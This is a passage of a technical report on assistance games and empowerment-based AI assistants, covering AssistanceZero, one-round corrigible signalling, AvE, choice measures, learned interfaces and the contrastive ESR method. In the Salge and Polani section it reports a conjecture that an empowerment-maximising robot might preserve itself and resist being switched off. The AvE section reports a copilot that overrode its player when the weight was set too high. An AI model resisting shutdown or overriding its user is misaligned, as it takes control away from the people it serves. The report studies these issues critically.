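The researchers also trained two assistants by imitation, to resemble how companies train commercial ones. The first learned from 10,000 sessions to predict a simulated builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, much as code-completion software does. The second was the first assistant trained further to copy the experienced human helper. A piKL person needed 245 building actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

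The comparison is less favourable to assistance games than it appears from these numbers. The second assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while commercial assistants learn from far more examples. The researchers also did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an assistant's outputs, because they thought single actions, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge.

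Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They were not told how the assistants differed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

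These results are strong for a study of this size, but AssistanceZero does not solve the full CIRL game. It searches for a good response to one fixed model of a person, not for the best pair of policies for the person and the assistant, so the modeled person never chooses to teach the assistant. It also has no guarantee of how close its response is to the best one.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals that people express in words. Their assistant gives up exact planning to make the problem manageable. It uses a language model to propose a few possible intentions, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and looks one step ahead to decide whether a question is worth asking. In household tasks with simulated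 users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions.

### A guarantee for one-step rounds

Two results from July 2026 instead prove more about simpler games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person takes one action each round, knowing their preference θ for that round, and the assistant, who sees only the action, replies once. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

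Suppose the corridor has twenty rooms and the person can knock once, twice or three times. Each of the robot's actions opens a particular group of doors. The robot's policy assigns one group to each number of knocks, and the person chooses the number that opens the room they want. If the person is equally likely to want any room, the best policy uses the three groups that together cover the most rooms. Adding a group helps less when the others already cover some of its rooms. This property of diminishing returns, called *submodularity*, allows efficient algorithms to reach the 63% (1 − 1/e) described in the previous section.

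The players' total shortfall from that level is called *regret*. Efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee a higher level. Choosing a fixed number of groups to cover as many rooms as possible is a problem called maximum coverage, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Every maximum coverage problem can be written as an assistance game like the one with the knocks. An efficient learning algorithm that reliably beat 63% would therefore imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is false.

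The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after each round, whereas a CIRL robot cannot learn from rewards. The preferences may change between rounds, but they must not depend on what the players have done. If they do, then in a game with three preferences and two actions for the person, the players can lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair of policies, however long they play. Long interactions under a single preference, such as building a house, remain an open problem. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gave an earlier guarantee for longer episodes, but only if the assistant commits to a policy first and the person responds to it optimally.

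### Games that one action can settle

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies games where the person's first action can reveal the goal completely. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, and the person goes first. The goal is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

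Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 20% and assumes, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants A must place a block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of A, which raises its probability only to 1/3. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot is certain they want B. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it, and the same is true for any starting probability of A below 1/3.

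The solution is for both players to reason one step further. Suppose the person expects the robot to reason as above but sometimes to choose the worse action (Boltzmann-rational with β = 1). The person's expected rewards are then:

| Person wants | Places block at side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

So a person who wants A starts at the side and a person who wants B starts on top. A robot that expects this knows the goal after one block, whatever it believed before.

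Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if the game is *action-separable*. This means that each goal has at least one action that signals it and no other goal, and that signalling loses no reward compared with playing alongside a robot that already knew the goal. The time needed to check this condition and compute the policies grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions.

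The class is narrow because it excludes games with more goals than the person has actions, and the building game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The staples game is also outside the class, because the person gives up 0.02 of reward to signal that they are nearly indifferent. Lazarski and Fisac leave open the case where an action rules out some goals but leaves more than one.

The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person who reasons in this way. If someone who wants B starts at the side, as they reasonably might if working alone, the robot becomes certain that they want A. Milli and Dragan's experiments suggest that some people would do this. Lazarski and Fisac answer that their robot is still easier to control, because the person can get either shape by choosing the right first block. This is an advantage only for people who have learned how the robot interprets each action.

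### Which part of the scaling objection survives

CIRL now works beyond toy problems, despite the usual objection that planning under uncertainty about rewards is intractable. AssistanceZero helped real people in a setting with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals by learning to predict the goal instead of calculating an exact belief.

The first half is still true. Nobody has an efficient way to find the best pair of policies in general, and the 63% limit shows that the problem is hard even in one-step games where a single planner controls both players. But this only limits what anyone can guarantee in the worst case, and an assistant doesn't have to be optimal to be useful, so it is a weak reason to abandon the approach.

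A better reason for doubt is that training AssistanceZero required a fast simulator, a large collection of example goals, a way to score any outcome against each goal, and a model of the person. The researchers had the first three because they designed the game. Contrastive training, which later sections describe, needs neither example goals nor scores.

The model of the person is the hardest of these to replace. AssistanceZero's training settings amount to about 8.2 million steps of play, which would take a real person 95 days at one step per second without a break. The assistant therefore has to learn almost everything from a simulated person, here based on recordings of five people.

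## How can a person's influence be measured without knowing their goals?

An assistant that increases a person's influence needs to measure how much the person could do from their current situation. Mutual information between the person's actions and the outcomes isn't enough alone, because it depends on how the person happens to behave. If someone nearly always leaves a light switch up, for example, the mutual information between the switch and the light is low, even though they could turn the light off at any time.

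Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, removed this dependence by taking the largest value that the mutual information could have. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel, and use it to describe how much a telephone line can carry. Here the person's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. The empowerment of a person in state s is

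E(s) = max over p of I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s)

where A₁ to A_T are the person's next T actions, S_T is the state after them, and p gives the probability of each possible sequence of actions. For the switch, the best p is half up and half down, so empowerment is 1 bit however rarely anyone touches it.

Taking the maximum also gives less weight to actions with unreliable results. Suppose one button in the corridor opens the left door, a second opens the right door, and a third opens one of the two at random. Someone who presses all three equally often has 0.67 bits of influence over which door opens. The best p assigns zero probability to the third button and gives 1 bit. For small problems, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best p by repeatedly moving probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

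If each action has only one possible outcome, the actions determine the outcome, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the outcome. This entropy is greatest when the outcomes are equally likely. An agent that can bring about k distinguishable outcomes therefore has an empowerment of log₂ k bits.

Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay still. It can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box next to the agent blocks some squares and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, the box's final position also counts as part of the outcome, and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. When the agent is dead, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero.

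As in the corridor, the figures depend on what the designer records, so pushing a box that the agent cannot see adds nothing to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a more recent version that counts whole routes instead of end points. Each of the 3,125 five-step sequences on the open grid then produces a different route, which gives 11.6 bits. Their version also lets the agent react to what it sees, whereas the 2005 formula fixes all T actions in advance. This matters if, for example, a label saying which button opens which door appears only after the person has set off.

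### From a drive to a duty

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general motive for an animal or robot, which they summarised as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also maximise the empowerment of the person it works with. The three laws, from Isaac Asimov's fiction, require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Salge and Polani argue that robots cannot reliably interpret a word such as "harm", but can work out how many outcomes a person is able to bring about, and that injury or death reduces this number.

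For each available action, the robot predicts the next state and calculates the person's empowerment there. It then chooses the action that leads to the highest empowerment. Nobody has to carry out the action sequences in the formula. For example, empowerment can be higher at the edge of a cliff because a person could jump, even if nobody does.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot moves there. It also avoids standing right beside the person, where its body would block their movement. Once it is far away, however, its position does not affect the person's empowerment, so it has no reason to come back. Salge and Polani therefore add a second quantity, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses. Maximising this keeps the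 robot within reach and rewards it for reacting consistently to the person.

They call the horizon T a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would oppose any restriction that reduces the person's options now but protects them later. They also conjecture that over a long enough horizon the robot would preserve itself for the person's sake, since a working robot extends what the person can do. Such a robot could have a reason to resist being switched off, unless the person would lose more influence by losing the ability to switch it off than by losing the robot. Their simulations don't test this.

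### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), and tested it with real users. The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general requirements, E_human is the person's empowerment and c sets its weight. Calculating empowerment at every training step was too slow for the user study, so they replaced it with a proxy. From the current state, a simulator plays out several sequences of random actions, called *rollouts*, and the program measures the variance of the states in which they end. If random actions lead to widely scattered places, the proxy treats the person as having a lot of influence.

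Their first experiment put a simulated person on a grid among blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. In one version, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surrounded them in the centre. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with average steps in brackets.

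| Assistant | Trapped in corner | Trapped in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers goal, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
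| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the assistants that failed often look better. Trials failed when an assistant that was wrong or unsure about the goal put a block on top of it. The simulated person then just waited beside the block, giving the assistant no new information, until the trial reached its 1,000-step limit. A real person would probably point or complain, so the experiment makes goal inference look less reliable than it could be. Even so, from the centre the person took almost twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant as with one that had the right short list.

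The user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's inputs and chose the thruster settings. It could not see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs and earned a reward for landing in the right place. Because the copilot learned from this reward, AvE was not unsupervised here in the sense used in this report. The study compared a copilot trained on the reward alone with one trained on both the reward and the proxy, which was calculated from 10 rollouts per state and weighted by 0.001.

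With a simulated pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the landing rate was 11.6% with no copilot, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. With a pilot that kept repeating its last action, the two copilots did about equally well (38.4% and 37.3%). Twenty people then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, in varying order. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, and the difference was highly significant.

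The players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Several said the craft was steadier but they had less control of the side thrusters. When the researchers set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft that has landed can't go anywhere else, so prioritizing options above all favors keeping it in the air.

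### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator to run its rollouts. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone. Their assistant maximises the *choice* of another agent, the leader, which they measure in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the leader can reach within n steps.
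- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader actually behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The assistant can estimate the first two by recording how often one state follows another. It holds its own actions fixed in the calculation so that it earns no reward for its own movements.

The argument for this objective comes from an earlier theoretical result that, for most possible rewards, the best policy leads towards states with more options. Helping someone reach such states is therefore likely to help them whatever they want, though this is not guaranteed for any particular person.

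Entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and later states only if the world is deterministic. Otherwise, it also counts random variation that the leader doesn't control. For example, if a broken lift stops at one of four floors at random, whichever button the passenger presses, the passenger has 2 bits of entropic choice but no influence over where the lift stops.

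Immediate choice has a different weakness, because the actions of a person who knows what they want have little entropy. With two open doors and the Boltzmann model from earlier in this report, someone indifferent between the rooms scores 1 bit. Someone who prefers one room by 1 unit of value, with β = 5, scores 0.06 bits. An assistant that maximises immediate choice therefore has a reason to steer people towards situations where they don't mind what happens.

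Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the measures only with simulated leaders. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. The assistant learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a second grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage and the leader needed no help. An assistant with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers the leader few choices.

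When tested on both grids with horizons from 1 to 12, AvE opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at horizons 1 and 2, so it behaved well in both cases only at horizon 2. The published AvE code uses a horizon of 10. This sensitivity is a serious practical problem because an assistant that cannot see the goal cannot tell which horizon is right.

In larger games, the researchers used only immediate choice. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and an assistant trained on the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants trained on the leader's choice protected the leader from pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because choice provides feedback at every step, whereas penalties for capture are rare. But in both games, the researchers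 calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, which an assistant for a real person would have to estimate.

### Learning an interface from the user's commands

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) considers a person who can act only through a machine, such as someone steering a robot arm with their eyes. The interface has to translate the person's raw signals into actions without knowing the task or receiving any feedback.

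Maximising the person's influence is not enough here. A keyboard with scrambled letters gives a typist as much influence as an ordinary one, since each key still produces one letter, but it is much harder to use. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. They therefore add the influence of commands on the next state to the information that the current state gives about the command:

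I(x; s) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

Here x is the command, and s and s′ are the states before and after it. The score is high when people use many different commands overall but each command can be predicted from the change of state. The program estimates the score by training a neural network to tell real pairs of commands and state changes from mismatched ones, so it doesn't need a simulator.

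The researchers first calculated this score for interfaces from earlier studies, using 540,000 time steps of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing games. It predicted how well people had done in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. In one set of Lunar Lander data, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. Measuring influence over the final state made the correlation positive, but the researchers knew to do this only because they had the true scores.

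They then trained interfaces from scratch. Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor, and the program rotated the direction of movement by a random angle. After every 10 attempts, the program calculated the score and tried another angle, up to 30 times. People reached targets much faster with the learned angles than with random ones, and the score correlated closely with performance across users and interfaces (rank correlation 0.87). The program tended to settle on a rotation of either 0 or 180 degrees. Like the switch wired upside down, a reversed mouse is perfectly predictable, and people can learn to compensate.

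In the hardest test, one of the researchers played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 games, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface had only 8 adjustable parameters because each new setting takes up the user's time, and no other experiment used more.

### What each method must know

None of the four methods needs the person's goal, but each needs other information.

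| Method | Model of the world | Information about the person | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and Polani | Must predict the effects of actions | Possible actions and what they can sense | Horizon, set in advance |
| Du and colleagues | Simulator for rollouts | Possible actions | Horizon, set in advance |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Learned from observed changes of state | Behaviour; for immediate choice, their policy | Horizon, or a single step |
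| Reddy and colleagues | None | Each command they give | Delay between command and effect |

Relying on a simulator is harder in larger worlds because random rollouts become less informative. With five actions and ten steps there are almost 10 million possible sequences, so 1,000 samples cover about one in ten thousand. If reaching a new room takes eight particular actions in a row, a random rollout of that length succeeds on average once in 390,625 tries. The sample will almost certainly miss it, so the assistant will give no credit for making the room reachable.

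A second problem with counting end states is that a thousand rollouts can reveal at most 1,000 different states, which caps the estimate at about 10 bits. On a grid of 49 squares, a person and two blocks can be arranged in 55,272 ways, and a person and ten blocks in more than 300 billion. Once nearly every rollout ends in a different state, every situation gets almost the same score, which gives the assistant little basis for choosing between actions. Salge and Polani had already warned that sampling works only in discrete, deterministic systems whose outcomes do not spread out too much.

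Variance avoids the ceiling, but it can fall when empowerment rises. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor has 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance of their position is 25. If they can also stop at three evenly spaced points between the ends, their empowerment rises to 2.32 bits but the variance falls to 12.5. An assistant that maximizes variance would therefore favor removing those stops. Variance also counts the effect of a gust of wind as the person's influence, unless the noise is the same in every state.

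For smooth physical systems, researchers can calculate empowerment without random rollouts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the usual method, which calculates how strongly each action would shift the future state, adds some noise, and spreads a limited amount of effort across the directions in which it has the most effect. This suits pendulums and vehicles, but it needs equations of motion and assumes that small changes in action have proportionate results, which is not true of unlocking a door.

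Myers and colleagues found in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that AvE scales badly. With two blocks on the grid, AvE did as well as their own method and learned faster. With more blocks, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, it scored below the random assistant in all three kitchens. In the most cramped kitchen, AvE scored 5 and the random assistant scored 69. Myers and colleagues were testing a rival method, but the arithmetic of random rollouts also suggests that AvE scales badly. Their method learns to estimate *effective empowerment*, the influence people exert as they actually behave, from recorded behaviour instead of random actions.

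## How does the contrastive method train an assistant?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A program records an assistant and a person acting together. Neural networks learn from the recordings to predict how likely each later state is, both with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. If knowing the action changes the prediction a lot, the person had influence at that moment, and the assistant receives a high reward.

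### Influence as people actually exert it

ESR measures the influence of one action at a time, as I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s), the mutual information between the person's action aᴴ and a later state s⁺, given the present state s.

The program draws the delay between s and s⁺ from a geometric distribution, in which a delay of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is nine steps, about half the delays are six steps or fewer, and about one in nine is more than twenty. The method therefore doesn't need a fixed horizon like the one that decided whether AvE opened a door or blocked a passage, but the designer still has to choose γ. The geometric distribution also matches ordinary discounting, because the expected reward in the drawn state, divided by 1 − γ, equals the expected discounted sum of rewards.

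Effective empowerment adds these amounts up over time, again with discounting:

E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aᴴ_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here πᴴ and πᴿ are the policies that the person and the robot follow. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment instead takes the maximum over every way the person could act. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. Someone who climbs to a summit and stays there has high empowerment, because many trails lead down. Effective empowerment is high for someone who actually sets off down different trails.

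Empowerment is a maximum over the ways a person could act, including how they actually act, so effective empowerment can never exceed it. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that effective empowerment may be far smaller. Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment mainly because they can record what the person does now, but not what a more capable person would do.

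The two measures also cover different numbers of actions. One action chosen from five can carry at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, whereas five steps on an open grid gave an empowerment of 5.93 bits. ESR makes up for this by adding the influence of each successive action. The same measure is also used outside assistance. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) averages it over the states an agent visits to indicate how capable the agent is.

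### Matching moments to futures

Calculating I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) directly would require the probability of every later state after every action. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that learning such probabilities for a single agent worked well for simple goals but poorly for goals with many dimensions. Contrastive learning is easier because it only has to learn ratios of probabilities.

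ESR trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the present state together with the robot's and the person's actions.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the present state and the robot's action, but leaves out the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

To compare a moment with a possible future, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. A high score means that the future is likely to follow that moment.

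The program takes N moments from the recordings, each with a later state from the same episode. It then scores every moment against every future, which gives N true pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. If f_ij is the score of moment i with future j, training maximises

Σ_i [ log( exp(f_ii) / Σ_j exp(f_ij) ) + log( exp(f_ii) / Σ_j exp(f_ji) ) ]

The first term measures how well the network picks out the future that followed each moment, and the second how well it picks out the moment that preceded each future. With four pairs, an untrained network gives each candidate a probability of 25%, so each term is ln 0.25 = −1.39. A network that always chose correctly with full confidence would score 0. Researchers call this objective symmetric InfoNCE, and ESR uses it twice, once to train φ with ψ and once to train φ′ with ψ.

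Many contrastive methods use only the first term, which leaves the scores partly undetermined. Adding 3 to all of one moment's scores doesn't change the first term, because it compares those scores only with one another. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best score can therefore contain an arbitrary function of the state and action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) points out that scores for different actions are then not comparable, and corrects each score by subtracting the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over random futures.

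In ESR, the arbitrary part would be included in the reward, and the assistant might seek out states where it happened to be large. The second term prevents this by comparing different moments for the same future. This rules out an arbitrary part that depends on the moment, but not one that depends on the future. With both terms, the arbitrary part can only be a constant.

The number of pairs also matters, because an InfoNCE estimate of mutual information from m pairs cannot exceed log m, which is 5.5 nats for 256 pairs (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE*). A single human action rarely carries that much information, but φ and φ′ also have to capture everything the present state reveals about the future, which can be far more in a large world. ESR then takes the small difference between their two scores,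 so a modest error in either score can exceed that difference.

### Two ratios and their difference

After successful training, the two scores for a future state g are

φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, aᴿ) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ) / P(g) ] − log C₂

P(g) is how often g appears as a later state in the recordings as a whole, and C₁ and C₂ are the constants. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(g):

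log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ) ] + log (C₂ / C₁)

The first part is positive if the person's action made g more likely and negative if it made g less likely. Its average over the futures that really follow is, by definition, the mutual information between the person's action and the future.

The second part adds the same amount at every step, and Myers and colleagues observe that it does not affect which policy is best. This holds if every episode has the same length. If the assistant can influence when an episode ends, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative constant gives it a reason to end the episode sooner.

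### One state worked by hand

Suppose the person in the corridor steps left or right with equal probability, and each step leads to the intended room 90% of the time and to the other room 10% of the time. Suppose also that each room makes up 5% of all the later states in the recordings. If the person steps left, the scores (without the constants) are:

| Room reached | Probability | Score with the action | Score without it | Difference |
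|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89 | ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.69 | ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 | −1.61 |

The average difference is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. A step to the right gives the same result. The lamp switch with the loose connection has the same figure, because both channels work nine times in ten. The 5% cancels in the subtraction.

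Now suppose a trolley blocks the way, so the person ends up in the same place whichever way they step. The action then makes no difference to the prediction, so the two scores are equal and the information is 0. Moving the trolley is therefore worth 0.368 nats at this step.

### An average, not a maximum

The information depends on the person's habits as well as on the corridor. Suppose the corridor is clear and the person still has 90/10 control, but steps left 90% of the time. They reach the left room 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the information falls to 0.146 nats.

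This example contradicts part of Myers and colleagues' explanation of their objective. They treat the futures that follow each action as a probability distribution, and compare each distribution with the average one. The usual measure of how much one distribution differs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their paper states that mutual information equals the divergence of the action whose futures differ most from the average. In fact it is the average of all the divergences, weighted by how often the person takes each action:

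| Share of steps to the left | Divergence for left | Divergence for right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |

The average equals the largest value only if every action the person uses has the same divergence. This happens when the person chooses actions according to the capacity-achieving distribution, which maximises the mutual information. In this corridor, that distribution is 50/50. Ji and colleagues state that the equality holds when the mutual information is as large as the person's options allow.

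The mistake affects what the assistant is trying to achieve but not the algorithm, which estimates the average. Myers and colleagues say their objective widens the range of futures a person can reach, yet ESR gives little weight to futures the person could reach but rarely tries to. If the person steps right only 1% of the time, giving them 90/10 control is worth 0.017 nats, less than a twentieth of its value to someone who uses both directions equally.

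This makes sense if the person has no interest in the right-hand room. But they may have stopped trying that door because it was always locked, in which case the assistant has almost no reason to unlock it. An assistant that maximised empowerment in the original sense would unlock the door in both cases. Garg and colleagues' warning about the gap between the two measures matters most for people whose past limits have shaped their habits.

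Habit also limits the reward, since an action can't carry more information than its own entropy. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses this limit to estimate influence. The limit is 0.325 nats for the person who steps left 90% of the time and 0.693 for someone equally likely to go either way, so an assistant can get more reward where the person is undecided. Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice has a similar weakness, but ESR at least requires the person's action to affect what happens next.

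### From information to a reward

The assistant's reward for an action is the difference between the two scores:

r(s, aᴿ) = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ)) · ψ(g)

where g is the later state that the program has drawn. Training repeats three steps:

1. The assistant and the person act together for an episode, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program uses the stored episodes to update the three networks with the contrastive objective.
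3. It calculates rewards for the stored steps and uses them to improve the assistant's policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

At first the networks are untrained, so the rewards are meaningless. The rewards improve as the networks train on more recordings, and training has to continue because the assistant's changing behaviour alters what the person can do.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is useful here because help often takes several moves. Suppose the robot needs two moves to shift the trolley, and the person's influence rises from 0 to 0.368 nats per step only after the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting now is worth 0.81 × 0.368 / 0.1 = 2.98. With a discount factor of 0, the robot considers only the next reward, so it has no reason to make the first move. Myers and colleagues compared these two settings, changing only how far ahead the assistant planned, and found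 that the assistant with a discount factor of 0 did far worse.

Individual rewards are noisy. In the worked example, the reward for a single step is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, even though the person's influence is constant. Myers and colleagues derived a version that averages over the possible futures by assuming that the representations of later states follow a normal distribution. This version worked less well than the noisy one.

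They also tested whether φ and φ′ need the robot's action as an input, which the definition of effective empowerment does not require. Including it improved learning considerably, especially in the more crowded grids. They suggest that it removes uncertainty about what the robot is doing, which makes it easier to tell true futures from mismatched ones.

But including the robot's action also changes what the networks measure. Suppose a person has two buttons that open two doors, and at every step the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the buttons. If the person can't see the coin, they have no influence over which door opens. But a network that takes the robot's action as input can predict the door perfectly from the button, so it gives the person 1 bit of influence. The robot would therefore earn the same reward for swapping the buttons at random as for leaving them alone.

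In general, if the person and the robot choose their actions independently in each state, including the robot's action can raise the measured influence but never lower it. Including it helped in the gridworld ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes), but that result doesn't rule out a problem in settings where the robot can act unpredictably in ways that matter to the person.

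### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first used the block-moving task from the AvE study, with the original two blocks and then with five, seven and ten. Ten blocks cover 40% of the 5 × 5 grid.

"Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards" compares ESR with an assistant that acted at random, AvE, and two assistants that inferred what the person wanted. One was Du and colleagues' goal-inference method, which had access to a model of the world, and the other estimated the person's reward from their behaviour. The older methods succeeded only with two blocks, and ESR clearly did best when there were more. In a grid with five blocks, the estimated information soon became positive and stayed so throughout training.

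The second test used the cooking game Overcooked. A network that imitated recorded human play took the person's part. Myers and colleagues averaged the results over several training runs, 15 in the cramped room and 5 in the coordination ring:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
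| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |

ESR was the only method that clearly beat a random partner, by 32% in the cramped room, 40% in the ring and 21% in the third kitchen. The ring had the largest percentage gain, but the scores there were tiny. In the usual version of Overcooked, a delivered soup earns 20 points, so if the scoring was the same, even the ESR pair averaged less than one soup per game in the ring.

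The random partner's 69 points in the cramped room suggest that the simulated cook did most of the work and that partners differed mainly in how much they got in the way. The paper doesn't report the cook's score when working alone, which would be needed to check this. It also doesn't include a partner trained on the game's real score, which would show how much help was possible.

In one episode in the ring, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead. A partner aiming only for a high score might well have finished the nearly full pot first.

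The reward-inference result is weak evidence about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The baseline used IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations how much an agent values each action and infers a reward that would explain those values. The assistant then pursued that single estimate, whereas one that solved the assistance game would keep a probability distribution over possible rewards, have reason to gather information before acting, and expect the person to teach it.

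Overcooked is also a poor test of goal inference, because the objective is the same in every game. The baseline failed to estimate one fixed reward from behaviour, which is a different problem from working out what a particular person currently wants. AssistanceZero, the strongest demonstration of an assistance game so far, used a different game and a different model of the person, so its scores are not comparable with ESR's.

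The other weakness is that the partners are simulated. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that earlier work on goal-agnostic assistance, including ESR, either used a simulated user or assumed that the user and any bystanders were adversaries. A partner that imitates human play doesn't get annoyed or change tactics when the assistant behaves oddly.

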